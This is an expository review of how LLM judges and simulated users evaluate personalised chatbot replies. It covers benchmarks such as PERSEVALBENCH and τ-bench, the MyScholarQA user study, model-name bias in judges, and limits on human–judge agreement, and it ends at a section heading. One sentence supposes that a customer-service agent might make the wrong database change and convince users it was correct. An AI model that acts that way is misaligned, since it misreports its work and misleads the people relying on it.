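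Good personalisation sometimes means leaving out a fact about the user. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges can recognise both under-personalised and over-personalised replies. In one of its 403 scenarios, a user has said that her daughter has a severe peanut allergy and then asks whether the girl could use a gym's nutrition station. An under-personalised reply recommends the station without mentioning the allergy. In another scenario, a user who rents out a holiday home asks about a restaurant's cancellation policy, and an over-personalised reply brings in her own strict rules for guests.

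Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the dialogues, and each scenario has one appropriate reply and one with a planned error. The error is under-personalisation, over-personalisation or a mix of both, such as following an old preference that the user has since changed. The judge reads the whole conversation and one reply, then labels the reply as right, under-personalised or over-personalised. For mixed errors, either error label counts as correct. Two graduate students did the same for 100 of the scenarios.

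The table gives the results on those 100 scenarios. A false alarm, or false rejection, is an appropriate reply that the rater marked as an error. The last column applies each rater's rates to an imaginary chatbot with 90% appropriate replies and the benchmark's mixture of errors in the other 10%. It shows a range because the published figures do not separate errors that the rater accepted from errors that the rater rejected but labelled as the wrong kind.

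| Rater | False alarms | Under-personalised replies recognised | Over-personalised replies recognised | All errors recognised | Score for a 90% chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.0% | 63.9% | 70.0% | 68.0% | 67–70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11.0% | 58.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 80–85% |
| GLM-5 | 9.0% | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.0% | 82–86% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.0% | 25.0% | 32.5% | 29.0% | 89–96% |
| People (average of two) | 5.5% | 94.4% | 56.3% | 76.0% | 85–87% |

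Kimi K2.5 would underrate this chatbot by at least 20 points. It recognised more errors than any other judge in the table, but it also rejected about a quarter of the appropriate replies, and a good chatbot gives many more appropriate replies than bad ones. Qwen3 32B had almost no false alarms but missed most of the errors, so it would probably score the chatbot higher than people would. The false alarm rates on all 403 scenarios were similar to those in the table: 24.6% for Kimi, 12.2% for GLM-5, 10.9% for DeepSeek and 2.5% for Qwen3. Liu and colleagues could not publish the individual results of a fifth judge, Claude Opus 4.6.

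The largest difference between people and judges was on under-personalised replies. The two students recognised 94.4% of them and the best judge in the table 63.9%. The judges often called these replies over-personalised instead, in 26.6% of verdicts across all five judges and all 130 replies. Some replies also contained an irrelevant personal detail, but excluding those replies only lowered the figure to 21.1%. A developer who trusted such a verdict would make the chatbot use less of what it knows about its users, when it had already used too little.

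People were no better than the judges at recognising over-personalisation, and Kimi beat both students. The correct labels come from the researchers' plan for each scenario, not from the students' opinions. The students may have overlooked some irrelevant details, or perhaps they did not mind them, just as Zhang's crowd workers did not mind hearing their traits named. If they did not mind, a judge that follows the plan exactly would score a chatbot lower than people would. The plan seems mostly reasonable, since where a judge's verdict contradicted it, both students sided with the plan in 72.8% of cases and both rejected it in only 7.8%.

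The judge raised many more false alarms when it was not given the messages that showed why a reply was appropriate, because correct use of the user's history then looked like invention. In a test on 50 scenarios, the average false alarm rate was 12.4% with the full conversation. It rose to 67.6% when the researchers removed the messages in which the user had stated the relevant preference, along with the assistant's answers to them, but only to 14.4% when they removed the same number of unrelated messages.

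A benchmark could easily make this mistake by shortening long conversations to save money. When judges saw only the six messages before the request, they rejected 30.6% of the appropriate replies on average. When they saw only the messages with the relevant evidence, they still rejected 24.0%, because other details in the replies depended on the missing messages. Highlighting the evidence within the full conversation kept the rejection rate for appropriate replies at 12.5%, but helped judges recognise errors only slightly better.

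Liu's group also had the judges score each reply from 1 to 5 for its use of the user's history. The appropriate reply scored higher than the faulty one in 63.0% of pairs, tied with it in 35.9%, and scored lower in only about 1%. When the judges saw both replies side by side, they chose the appropriate one 89.0% of the time. As in Personalized RewardBench, the judges were better at choosing between two replies than at scoring them separately. However, a live chatbot usually gives one reply at a time, without a faulty version to compare it with.

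### High scores for knowing nothing

A judge's personalisation score can rise even when the chatbot has no information about the user. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) showed this in *APM* with 100 ordinary requests. They collected replies from Qwen3.5 27B and the much smaller 0.8B version. They also told the larger model to write as if it knew the user well and, separately, to write warmly. Neither model received any facts about anyone, so none of the replies could be truly personalised.

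OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored the replies for general quality and then for personalisation, first with no information about a user, then with a randomly chosen list of style traits, and finally with a description of an invented person.

| Replies | General quality | Personalisation, no user information | Personalisation, random traits | Personalisation, invented person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
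| Larger model | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| Smaller model | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
| Larger model, pretending to know the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| Larger model, writing warmly | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |

Pretending raised the personalisation score from 1.90 to 8.89 while general quality fell. That increase must come from surface cues. It was much smaller when the judge had a description of a person to compare the reply with, at about one point, so an informed judge is harder to fool. (The scale supposedly ran from 1 to 10, but two of the averages are below 1, so the judge must sometimes have given lower scores.)

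The smaller model scored 16% to 30% lower than the larger one on personalisation, although neither had any information about the user. Spohn and colleagues conclude that the judge does not distinguish personalisation from general quality. A benchmark that reports the result as personalisation would credit the larger model with adapting to users it had no information about, even if better replies do suit most people better.

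The general quality of the replies may also explain part of the compression in Personalized RewardBench. The replies that avoided the rubric were otherwise well written, with average human ratings of at least 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. The judge gave them 0.39 for meeting the user's needs, while people gave them 0.12. The same judge, also using the users' rubrics, gave an average of only 0.12 to 0.15 to answers from a model with half a billion parameters. The human scores suggest that the fluent replies rarely addressed the rubric in a useful way, even if some touched on it by accident.

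There were no human ratings in the experiment by Spohn's group, so it cannot give a signed gap. It does show that the scores moved when personalisation had not changed. The researchers' solution is to make the judge's general preferences cancel out. The judge scores ten separate matters of style, such as how casual or persuasive a reply is. For each one, a random draw decides whether the imaginary user likes or dislikes that style, and in the second case the score s becomes 11 − s. The expected score for a reply that ignores the user is then

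½ × s + ½ × (11 − s) = 5.5

whatever s is. In the experiment, the four sets of replies received between 5.40 and 5.52, as they should.

The full benchmark uses the same idea. It links each trait in a user's way of writing to a randomly chosen preference, so enthusiastic users might prefer persuasive replies in one run and dislike them in the next. A chatbot can score above the baseline only by learning the link. This removes unearned credit for fluency or warmth, but a judge that hardly notices a change in style would still underrate the improvement in a chatbot that does adapt.

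### Ninety per cent agreement, on an easier question

The result most favourable to judges comes from Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026), in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*. They summarised people's posts on the social network Bluesky into short profiles and used these to train models to personalise replies. They tested the models on requests for advice, creative ideas and leisure tips from URS Bench, a 2024 collection of real users' questions. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, the same model that had given 8.89 to replies not written for any particular person.

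To check the judge, nine computer science graduate students made 419 comparisons between two replies to the same request. They saw the user's profile and chose the reply that was more personalised and useful. The judge agreed with the majority of the students 90.14% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. These two figures imply a chance agreement of almost exactly 50%, so the high agreement is not due to one choice being much more common than the other. No whole number out of 419 gives 90.14%, so there must have been fewer than 419 distinct pairs. Presumably several students judged the same pair and their votes were combined.

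This agreement is strong, and higher than the 85% between GPT-4 and people on MT-Bench. But the question was easier than the one Zhang's crowd workers answered. The replies came from two small models before and after training, so many pairs probably contained a generic reply and a clearly personalised one. The students had to choose the more personalised reply as well as the more useful one, and a reply that visibly uses information about the user has an advantage on personalisation. Zhang's workers only said which reply they preferred, and more than half the time they did not prefer the personalised one.

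The trained models sometimes forced personal details into a reply. One of them answered a question about hazardous incidents by relating it to the user's interest in *Barbie* and the anime series *Tamako Market*. Li and colleagues count this as over-personalisation, but they do not report how the judge or the students rated such replies.

The agreement was also measured on choices between replies, while the published results are average scores from 1 to 10. No humans scored the replies on that scale, so we don't know whether the judge's scores are too high or too low, or by how much. The researchers had a second judge, Qwen3 235B, rescore the replies. It ranked the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.945), but its scores differed from the first judge's by about one point throughout. That is more than the 0.82 points that Gemma 3 4B gained from the training, so comparing an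 old score from one judge with a new score from the other could hide the whole improvement or double it.

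## A research assistant tested by its own users

In most of the studies of personalised replies, people rated text written for somebody else. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from the people the text was written for. They built a research assistant, tested it with LLM judges and synthetic users, and then had 21 researchers try it with their own papers and questions. The researchers liked most of what it produced but complained about faults that the judges' scores had not revealed.

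### How MyScholarQA tailors a report

The assistant, MyScholarQA, searches the scientific literature and answers a question with a long, cited report. It first reads a few papers the user has chosen and infers a profile of what the user knows, how they do research and write, which positions they take and whom they write for. For each new question, it then proposes ways to adapt the report to that profile, called actions, such as adding a topic to the search or leaving out definitions the user already knows. The user picks or edits the actions, and the system writes the report and highlights the passages that follow them.

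### Tests with synthetic users

For the first evaluation, Balepur and colleagues paired questions from one public collection with sets of papers from another. Each set represented a user, although nobody had asked the question with those papers in mind. LLM judges scored the results on more than ten measures, including whether the inferences about the user were accurate, the actions were relevant to the question, and the report followed those actions.

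One test compared the personalised actions with generic ones the system wrote without a profile. The personalised actions won 91% to 95% of the judged comparisons. In an earlier study, however, five students had liked the two kinds about equally.

The judge had probably not misread the actions. One of the researchers graded 30 to 50 examples for each measure without seeing the judge's verdicts, and on this measure the two agreed 93.3% of the time. The judge could tell which actions were more personalised, but this was a poor guide to which ones users would prefer. (Five people are too few to show that users had no preference at all.)

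The judges did rate personalised actions as less relevant to the question than generic ones, especially when the user's papers were about something else. Actions written by DeepSeek scored 0.765 for relevance when the papers were close to the question and 0.69 when they were not.

### What the researchers disliked

The 21 participants were computer scientists who already used similar tools, and 19 of them used OpenAI's. Each brought five papers and three questions to a 90-minute interview. They explained their reasoning aloud while correcting the profile, choosing actions and rating the reports. In total, they made 1,044 judgments and were satisfied in 73% of cases.

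One researcher sorted the complaints by type, and a second checked 60 of the judgments and agreed with 90% of them. The table shows the nine most common faults. The paper gives only percentages, but they are consistent with totals of 156 complaints about profiles, 89 about actions and 79 about reports.

| Part | Fault | Complaints | Share of complaints about that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms that do not fit the user's field | 43 | 27.6% |
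| Profile | A trait of some papers applied to the user in general | 28 | 17.9% |
| Profile | A convention of the field presented as a personal habit | 20 | 12.8% |
| Profile | A contrast that misdescribes the user | 19 | 12.2% |
| Actions | Too narrow | 39 | 43.8% |
| Actions | Too far from the question | 21 | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague | 30 | 38.0% |
| Report | Unwanted style or format | 20 | 25.3% |
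| Report | Part of an action ignored | 18 | 22.8% |

In one example, the system presented a convention as a personal habit by inferring that a user lists the contributions of each paper. The inference is true, but it doesn't help tailor a report because most computer scientists do the same. The system's prompt had forbidden this inference.

An action can be too narrow even when it fits the profile. Suppose a researcher who works on one technique asks for an overview of a field, and the system offers to focus the search on that technique. The offer matches the researcher's papers, but the narrower search would miss most of the field.

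A user might also want bullet points but receive paragraphs. Nobody could reliably infer that preference from the user's papers, since people rarely write papers in the format they want for a quick report.

Balepur and colleagues write that their offline measures missed all nine faults. But some of the measures should have caught some of them. The relevance score was meant to detect actions that strayed from the question, and another score checked whether the report followed the chosen actions. The judges were set up to check for the right faults but either missed them or applied a different standard from the users. Some of the rarer complaints were harder to detect without the user. Participants objected to inferences that were true but unimportant to them, and rejected some actions because they doubted the system could carry them out.

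### Four judges try to predict the complaints

The researchers then tested whether LLM judges could have found these faults if asked about them directly. They matched each disliked output with two that the same user had liked, one chosen at random and one as similar as possible in style. Four judges received the same context as the user, a description of the fault, and six examples. They had to predict whether the user was satisfied with each output.

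Users had liked two of every three outputs, so a judge that always predicted satisfaction would be right 67% of the time. None of the four judges beat that for any of the nine faults. Giving them fewer examples made little difference, as did leaving out the description of the fault and asking only whether the user would be satisfied.

However, the samples were small. With three outputs per complaint, the nine tests had between 54 and 129 outputs each. In the smallest test, a judge would have needed to be right about 80% of the time to beat 67% at the usual 5% significance level. Balepur and colleagues used a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests.

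A judge can also have an accuracy below 67% and still detect much of what users dislike. If it flagged 90% of the disliked outputs and half of the liked ones, it would be right only 63% of the time. It would be too harsh, but a higher threshold for flagging might make it useful. The paper reports only accuracy, so we can't tell whether the four judges predicted too many complaints or too few.

The accuracy figures alone therefore do not rule out harshness or leniency, but the complaints suggest that the judges also lacked information. Two researchers with similar papers may want different formats or different amounts of detail. If a judge isn't told which researcher it is judging for, raising or lowering all its scores will not help.

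The result comes from one system and one profession, and none of the judges had special training. Balepur and colleagues think a judge trained on many real users' ratings might do better. The liked outputs were also chosen for their similarity to disliked ones, which made the test harder than ordinary use, where good and bad outputs may be easier to tell apart.

### What a user's past ratings add

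In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a judge has some of the missing information. Ninety users, many of them students, talked in Chinese with an assistant about recipes, gifts, travel and learning new skills, and rated 6,474 of its replies from 1 to 5. The judges all ran on Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

Scores from five judges with no information about the user had rank correlations of only 0.11 to 0.16 with the user's own ratings. Another judge received a summary of how the user had rated replies on other kinds of task and what had disappointed them. Its scores had a correlation of 0.37 after the researchers adjusted them to match the spread of the user's earlier ratings.

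Much of this improvement may come from information about how generously the user rates. One user's 4 may mean the same as another's 5, and a judge without past ratings can't adjust for this. A far simpler method, which reused the user's rating of a similar earlier reply, reached 0.35.

The summary was more useful for finding replies that had left the user dissatisfied (a score of 3 or lower). At this task, the judge with the summary had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.37, compared with 0.30 for the best judge without user information and 0.24 for the simple method. Even with the summary, the judge made many mistakes, so past ratings provide only part of the information it needs.

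### Few studies ask the user

Balepur and colleagues surveyed papers from the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading venue for language technology research, to find out how often researchers test personalisation on real users. They found 43 papers with "personalized" or "personalization" in the title and kept the 31 that introduced a new method or evaluation. Of these, 18 used LLM judges, but only 10 of those checked whether the judges were reliable.

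Only two of the 31 papers had real users supply the input and rate the result. One was an earlier paper by Balepur with eight users, and the other studied Scholar Inbox, a scientific paper recommender, using ratings from 1,233 users. A search of titles will have missed some relevant work, and one person did all the classification. The paper also gives two counts of how many of the 31 relied on synthetic data, 17 in the main text and 14 in the appendix. These problems are unlikely to change the conclusion that tests with real users are rare. Another exception is *Bespoke* (2025), a benchmark for personalised search assistants that uses long-term feedback from human annotators.

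Balepur and colleagues warn that user studies have weaknesses too. Users may reject an action because they have a low opinion of the system, not because the action doesn't interest them. One participant avoided complex actions until the system had proved that it understood the basics. Participants also had to guess how useful the tool would be in their work, which a 90-minute session cannot show. Some trusted the highlighting too much and assumed that the report had ignored an action if no passage was highlighted for it, when the system might only have failed to mark the passage.

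For these reasons, Balepur and colleagues recommend combining methods. LLM judges can cheaply check basic qualities such as citation accuracy, and interviews can then reveal what those checks miss. The researchers also want longer studies that record how people use the reports, such as which citations they open.

### Simulated users make agents look better

In some benchmarks, an LLM replaces the user during the conversation as well as afterwards. τ-bench, for example, tests customer-service agents, which are models that can look up and change records. An LLM plays a customer who wants to return a purchase or change a flight. After the conversation, a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to the database and, where the task requires it, gave the customer the right information.

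*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 LLMs playing the customer in all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on 18 of the shopping tasks, with the older GPT-4o as the agent.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of symptoms and asked them to name possible conditions and decide what kind of care to seek. Most consulted one of three LLMs from 2024, now long out of date. Later, LLMs playing patients did the same task with those three models.

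| Test | With people | With simulated users | Error of the simulation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: task completed | 63.6% | up to 77.8% | up to +14.2 |
| Seshadri and colleagues: task completed, US participants | 45.2% | 50.0% | +4.8 |
| Bean and colleagues: relevant condition named | under 34.5% | 60.7% | over +26 |
| Bean and colleagues: right kind of care chosen | under 44.2% | 57.3% | over +13 |

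The simulations in the table all overestimated how well the systems would work with people. (The 50% for Seshadri's tasks is a result of the design, since the researchers chose three tasks at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%.)

Simulated users are easier to help because they give clear, complete information. In one of Zhou's tasks, a person returning an air purifier answered a request for identification with just a name and postcode, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, replied in full sentences, explained that it did not have the order number, and finished in three turns. In 16 of 30 conversations sampled from Bean's study, the user's first message left out symptoms the chatbot needed to know.

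Human participants also make more mistakes than simulated users. Seshadri's group examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. Some of the participants' mistakes may be due to the role-play, since a paid participant has less reason to care about an imaginary order than about a real one.

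Zhou's result may understate the difference between people and simulations. GPT-5 screened the human sessions for quality, and only those it passed entered the study. In a check on 51 sessions, it wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 good ones and wrongly accepted 2 of the 11 bad ones, so it passed 71% of the sessions, while a person would have passed 78%. If GPT-5 tended to reject blunt or careless participants, those who remained would be more like the simulated customers.

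### When the simulation is too pessimistic

Some simulated users make an agent look worse than it is. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people, and the agent succeeded less often with all four than with real people. Zhou's group attributes this to the models' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

Seshadri and colleagues found that whether the agent did better with simulated customers or with people also depended on the difficulty of the task. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans.

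Regression to the mean probably explains part of the first difference, as it did with the essays. The researchers classed a task as hardest if the agent failed it in all five simulated runs, and some of those failures will have been bad luck. If every underlying success rate from 0% to 100% were equally likely beforehand, new simulated runs of these tasks would succeed about 14% of the time. The same calculation gives 57% for the tasks with three successes in five, still far above 39.0%. The evidence is therefore stronger for the overestimate on moderately difficult tasks than for the underestimate on the hardest ones, although each group contained only three tasks.

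The error also varied between groups of users. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white American speakers of standard English, almost exactly the simulated average. With Black speakers of African American English it succeeded 39.4% of the time, so the simulation was about 11 points too high for them.

Changing the simulator can move a score as much as changing the judge. One agent's success rate across all 115 shopping tasks rose from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Giving the simulator better instructions may not solve the problem. Zhou's group told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but also more hesitant than real people, and its overall similarity to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

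### Judging the same conversations

Zhou and colleagues also had people and GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations between people and the agent, so the gap between their scores shows whether the judge was too generous or too harsh. GPT-5.1 rated the experience much higher than people did, by 1.11 points on a three-option question about whether the agent seemed human and by 0.83 points on a five-option question about using the agent again. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did, by 0.15 points. A benchmark using this judge would overestimate how much people liked the agent and underestimate how often they thought it had succeeded.

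The results of the program that checks the database did not match users' opinions either. Users reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures and in no more than about 67% of those it had passed, so the program's result for a conversation barely predicted the user's opinion. Even so, if the program passed 63.6% of these conversations, users would have reported success in about 68%, and the official score would be only about five points too low.

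The users may sometimes have been wrong. They could not inspect the database, so an agent could have made the wrong change and convinced them it was correct. The program could also fail an agent for solving the problem in an acceptable way that the program's designers had not expected.

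## When the human ratings are in doubt, and whose judgement should count

A gap between judge and human scores can come from errors in the human scores. If users rate a chatbot 0.3 points too generously because they have heard it is the best available, a judge that scores its answers correctly will seem 0.3 points too harsh. It helps to know what the human scores measured and how much they varied by chance before adjusting a judge to match them.

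### Ratings that follow the advertising

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how much a model's description can change people's ratings of it. They gave each of 162 crowd workers one of six models from the GPT and Claude families, the strongest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Participants first read a page about a model from the same family, which gave its name, release year and scores out of four for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of participants, the page described the model they were about to use. The oversold third read about a stronger model, and the undersold third read about a weaker one.

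Participants then worked with the chatbot on three tasks. They tried to recreate a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and invented funny phrases to fit sets of letters, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. Before and after the session, they rated the chatbot's usefulness and ease of use (out of five) and its intelligence (out of seven).

Before using their models, the oversold group rated them 4.21 for usefulness and 5.46 for intelligence on average, compared with 3.96 and 4.79 in the undersold group. The gap narrowed during the session but did not close, even though two thirds of the oversold group used the weakest model in the family and none used the strongest, while two thirds of the undersold group used the strongest. The paper's tests cover the gap before use and the change during the session, but not the gap that remained, so its size is uncertain.

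The description had no detectable effect on the quality of participants' finished work, which GPT-5 scored from 1 to 5. Each step from undersold to oversold changed that score by 0.14 standard deviations (p = 0.28), while each step up to a better model raised it by 0.44 (p = 0.0006). The quality of the work also did not predict how participants' opinion of the chatbot changed (standardised coefficients of −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence). Whether the chatbot had met their expectations was a much better predictor (0.47 and 0.50).

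This is good evidence that descriptions affect ratings, but weaker evidence that performance doesn't. A person who expects a good chatbot and gets one has no reason to change their opinion, so performance could be linked to the final rating without being linked to the change in opinion. Errors in GPT-5's scores would also hide part of any link. Morabito and colleagues extend their warning to Chatbot Arena, but people there compare anonymous models, so a description can influence them only if they recognise a model from its answers.

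Morabito and colleagues leave open whether a model's name affects LLM judges too, but other studies show that it can. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge texts under true and false model names. False names moved the votes by up to 50 percentage points and the quality ratings by up to 12. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the model name shown on a research proposal significantly changed its score, while the model that wrote it made no significant difference.

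The effect also depends on the text. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports a case in which Claude scored a text 0.77 points higher when the label credited a rival model. Hiding the name is the obvious remedy for both human raters and LLM judges, but researchers have not yet established how reliably it works for LLM judges.

### How closely a judge can match people who disagree

Morabito's group checked GPT-5's scores against human ratings. For each task, three members of their laboratory rated 54 pieces of work without knowing which model had helped produce them. The raters often disagreed, especially about which phrases were funny, and this limits how closely any judge can match their ratings.

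The limit follows from the way averages work. Suppose any two raters correlate at r, and the judge is compared with the average of k raters. Another person of the same kind would be expected to correlate with that average at

r / √(r + (1 − r)/k)

A judge that captured exactly what the raters have in common, with no quirks of its own, would do better:

√r / √(r + (1 − r)/k)

*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the first limit for a typical human rater and the second for an ideal model. The values in the last two columns of the table come from applying the formulas to Morabito's figures. They are approximate because the formulas assume ordinary correlations and the study used rank correlations.

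| Task | Two people with each other | Judge with the average of three people | Expected for a fourth person | Expected for an ideal judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0.387 | 0.575 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Job message | 0.280 | 0.171 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Funny phrases | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

On the funny phrases, even an ideal judge would reach only about 0.68, so GPT-5's 0.156 is not as bad as it looks next to a perfect 1. It is still less than half of what would be expected of a fourth person.

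Morabito and colleagues reach a conclusion more favourable to the judge. Averaged over the tasks, the judge's correlation with people was 0.301 and people's correlation with each other was 0.298, which they treat as equal. But the judge was compared with the average of three people's ratings, which is an easier target. On a fair comparison, GPT-5 did slightly better than a fourth person on the pictures and worse on the other two tasks. With only 54 pieces of work per task, the shortfalls could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the job messages runs from about −0.10 to 0.42.

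The judge and the raters also had different information about the job messages. GPT-5 read the job advertisement, while the raters saw only the message. GPT-5 gave full marks, including for sounding human, to a message that copied whole phrases from the advertisement.

On average, GPT-5 scored work done with GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did, and work done with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The difference between the two families could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

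Comparing a judge with the average of several people's ratings, rather than with each person's, can reverse a conclusion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people and five LLM judges. On whether an answer met the task's checkable requirements, the judges had an average correlation of 0.519 with the mean of the three people's ratings, while the people correlated at 0.474 with one another. The judges therefore seemed to outperform people, but their correlation with one person at a time was only 0.418, lower than the correlation between people.

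The judges did worse on criteria that were harder to check. For language quality, their scores had a correlation of 0.207 with individual people's scores, while people's scores had a correlation of 0.357 with one another. For invented facts, the correlations were 0.239 and 0.364. Disagreement between people explains why none of these correlations is close to 1, but it cannot explain why the judges did worse than people. The judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.35 with one another on both criteria, so agreement among the judges did not show that they agreed with people.

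A larger panel gives the judge a greater advantage. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge correlated at 0.715 with the mean of 16 experts, well above the experts' correlation with one another. But if every pair of experts correlated at 0.5, each expert would be expected to correlate at about 0.69 with the mean of 16 others. *Judge's Verdict* avoids this advantage by calculating the judge's kappa with each annotator separately. In the managerial study, the judge also clearly scored too low on one criterion, averaging 3.50 out of 5 against the experts' 4.59, despite a correlation of 0.70.

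Sometimes people agree so well that the limit hardly matters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.967. If a judge's scores differ much from theirs, chance variation between the annotators does not explain the difference. The annotators could still all be wrong in the same way, for example if they had all read the same flattering description.

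### Four things a human score can mean

Human scores may also measure different things. A high score may mean that the user was pleased, that the user was helped, that an expert finds the answer sound, or that outsiders prefer it.

Only users know whether they were pleased, but their expectations can affect how pleased they are. Users may also like something an expert would mark down, or be indifferent to something an expert values. In tests of Google's health coach, experts preferred the coach to plain Gemini much more often than users did when judging empowerment.

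It is harder to know whether the chatbot helped the user, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Users can easily mistake feeling more confident for being helped. In Morabito's study, participants' gain in confidence correlated at only 0.21 with the quality of their work. The best evidence is a measured outcome and a comparison group. In the British study of medical advice, most people who consulted a chatbot still chose the wrong kind of care, though it presumably seemed right to them. Measured outcomes have limits too, since a single decision about an imaginary illness is weak evidence about long-term health.

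An expert can say whether advice meets professional standards, but may not know enough about the person. A regular bedtime, for example, is sound advice for most people but useless to someone who works shifts. Experts also differ from one another. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used scores that nine experts had given to business proposals based on patents. With the same prompt, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave exactly the same score as one expert 33.8% of the time and as another only 2.3% of the time.

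Lin's group then used model editing, which directly changes a model's internal values, to make the model imitate each expert. Adding the expert's own written criteria to the background information made the imitation worse for seven of the nine experts. The researchers suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they cannot put into words, or that they rationalised their scores, since they wrote their criteria after scoring. The editing method may also handle long descriptions badly.

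Outside raters know what they prefer, and a large enough group of them can show which answers are popular. When they rate on someone else's behalf, they have to guess what that person would prefer, and their instructions determine what the rating covers. The six annotators in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) compared answers to coding requests on behalf of a user described to them, and were told that correctness was not the criterion. An LLM judge that checked whether the code worked could disagree with them without either being wrong.

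### Guessing what someone else wants

An LLM judge scoring a reply written for a particular person has to predict that person's preference from the outside. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested how well models do this. The study gave them a persona, a short description of a real person, and asked which of two responses that person would choose. It then compared the predictions with the ground truth in four existing datasets. GPT-4, the best judge at the time, averaged 72.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing.

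That average overstates how well the judge performs because it includes a collection of Reddit posts on which GPT-4 scored 94.6%. In that collection, one option openly matched the persona, and the researchers doubt that this represents real personalisation. On the other three collections, the average was about 65%.

Crowd workers did the same guessing task, with the same descriptions, for 300 of the questions, which were taken from American opinion surveys. The majority of three workers was right on 190 questions (63.3%) and GPT-4 on 187 (62.3%). The similar scores suggest that the descriptions contained too little information, since a person's age, education and religion do not determine their views on most subjects.

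GPT-4 was right more often when it reported high certainty. On the survey questions, it was right about 80% of the time when it put its certainty at 80 or more out of 100, and 60% of the time otherwise. On a collection of users' choices between chatbot replies, the figures were about 90% and 70%. However, it was this certain about only 16% of the survey questions and 12% of the chatbot choices, so a benchmark that kept only these cases would leave out most of what it was meant to measure.

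The judge's high certainty did not always reflect the person's particular tastes. In the chatbot-reply comparisons, GPT-4's confident guesses were still right 88% of the time when the researchers cut the persona down to the person's religion. One reply was often so much better that almost anyone would have chosen it.

A judge's agreement with outsiders therefore does not show that it agrees with the user. Suppose outsiders pick the user's choice 63% of the time, as the crowd workers did, and a judge agrees with the outsiders 90% of the time. With two options, whenever the judge and the outsiders disagree, exactly one of them matches the user. The judge could match the user anywhere between 53% and 73% of the time, depending on how those disagreements split.

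Li and colleagues call their judge a reliable stand-in for human preferences because it agreed with graduate students about 90% of the time. The students may have guessed better than Dong's crowd workers, since the profiles drew on people's own posts, but nobody checked their guesses with the people behind the profiles.

### Can only the author of a request judge the reply?

*ExPerT* (Salemi, Killingback and Zamani, 2025) argues that only the person who wrote a prompt can reliably assess a personalised reply. Researchers can seldom bring the same people back for every new study, so they use something each person has already written, such as a product review, as the reference answer.

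ExPerT uses an LLM to divide the author's reference text and the generated text into topics, each with its supporting sentences. The LLM then pairs the topics and decides whether each pair matches in content and in writing style. The final score combines how much of the reference the generated text covers with how much of the generated text has a counterpart in the reference.

To test ExPerT, 20 annotators compared 100 pairs of generated texts. Three of them judged each pair, choosing the text closer to the author's own. ExPerT agreed with the majority 74% of the time, compared with 69% for the best existing methods. This shows that ExPerT judges similarity roughly as people do, but by the researchers' own argument it cannot show that the authors would have liked the chosen texts, because none of them took part.

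Similarity is also an imperfect substitute for preference. A generated review could score too low because it was clearer than the author's own or made a good point the author had missed, even if the author would have preferred it. People also want to read some things in a form they would never write, as the MyScholarQA interviews showed with bullet points.

The argument holds for preferences, since only the user can say with authority whether a reply has the tone, length or emphasis they wanted. But users are less reliable on other matters. The people who played customers in the shop and airline tasks often reported success when the agent had failed, and the participants in Morabito's study who had been oversold on their chatbot thought too highly of it from the start.

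A study of personalised health advice might ask users whether the advice fits their lives and ask clinicians whether it is safe. Averaging their ratings would hide the difference between dangerous advice that users like and safe advice that they won't follow.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

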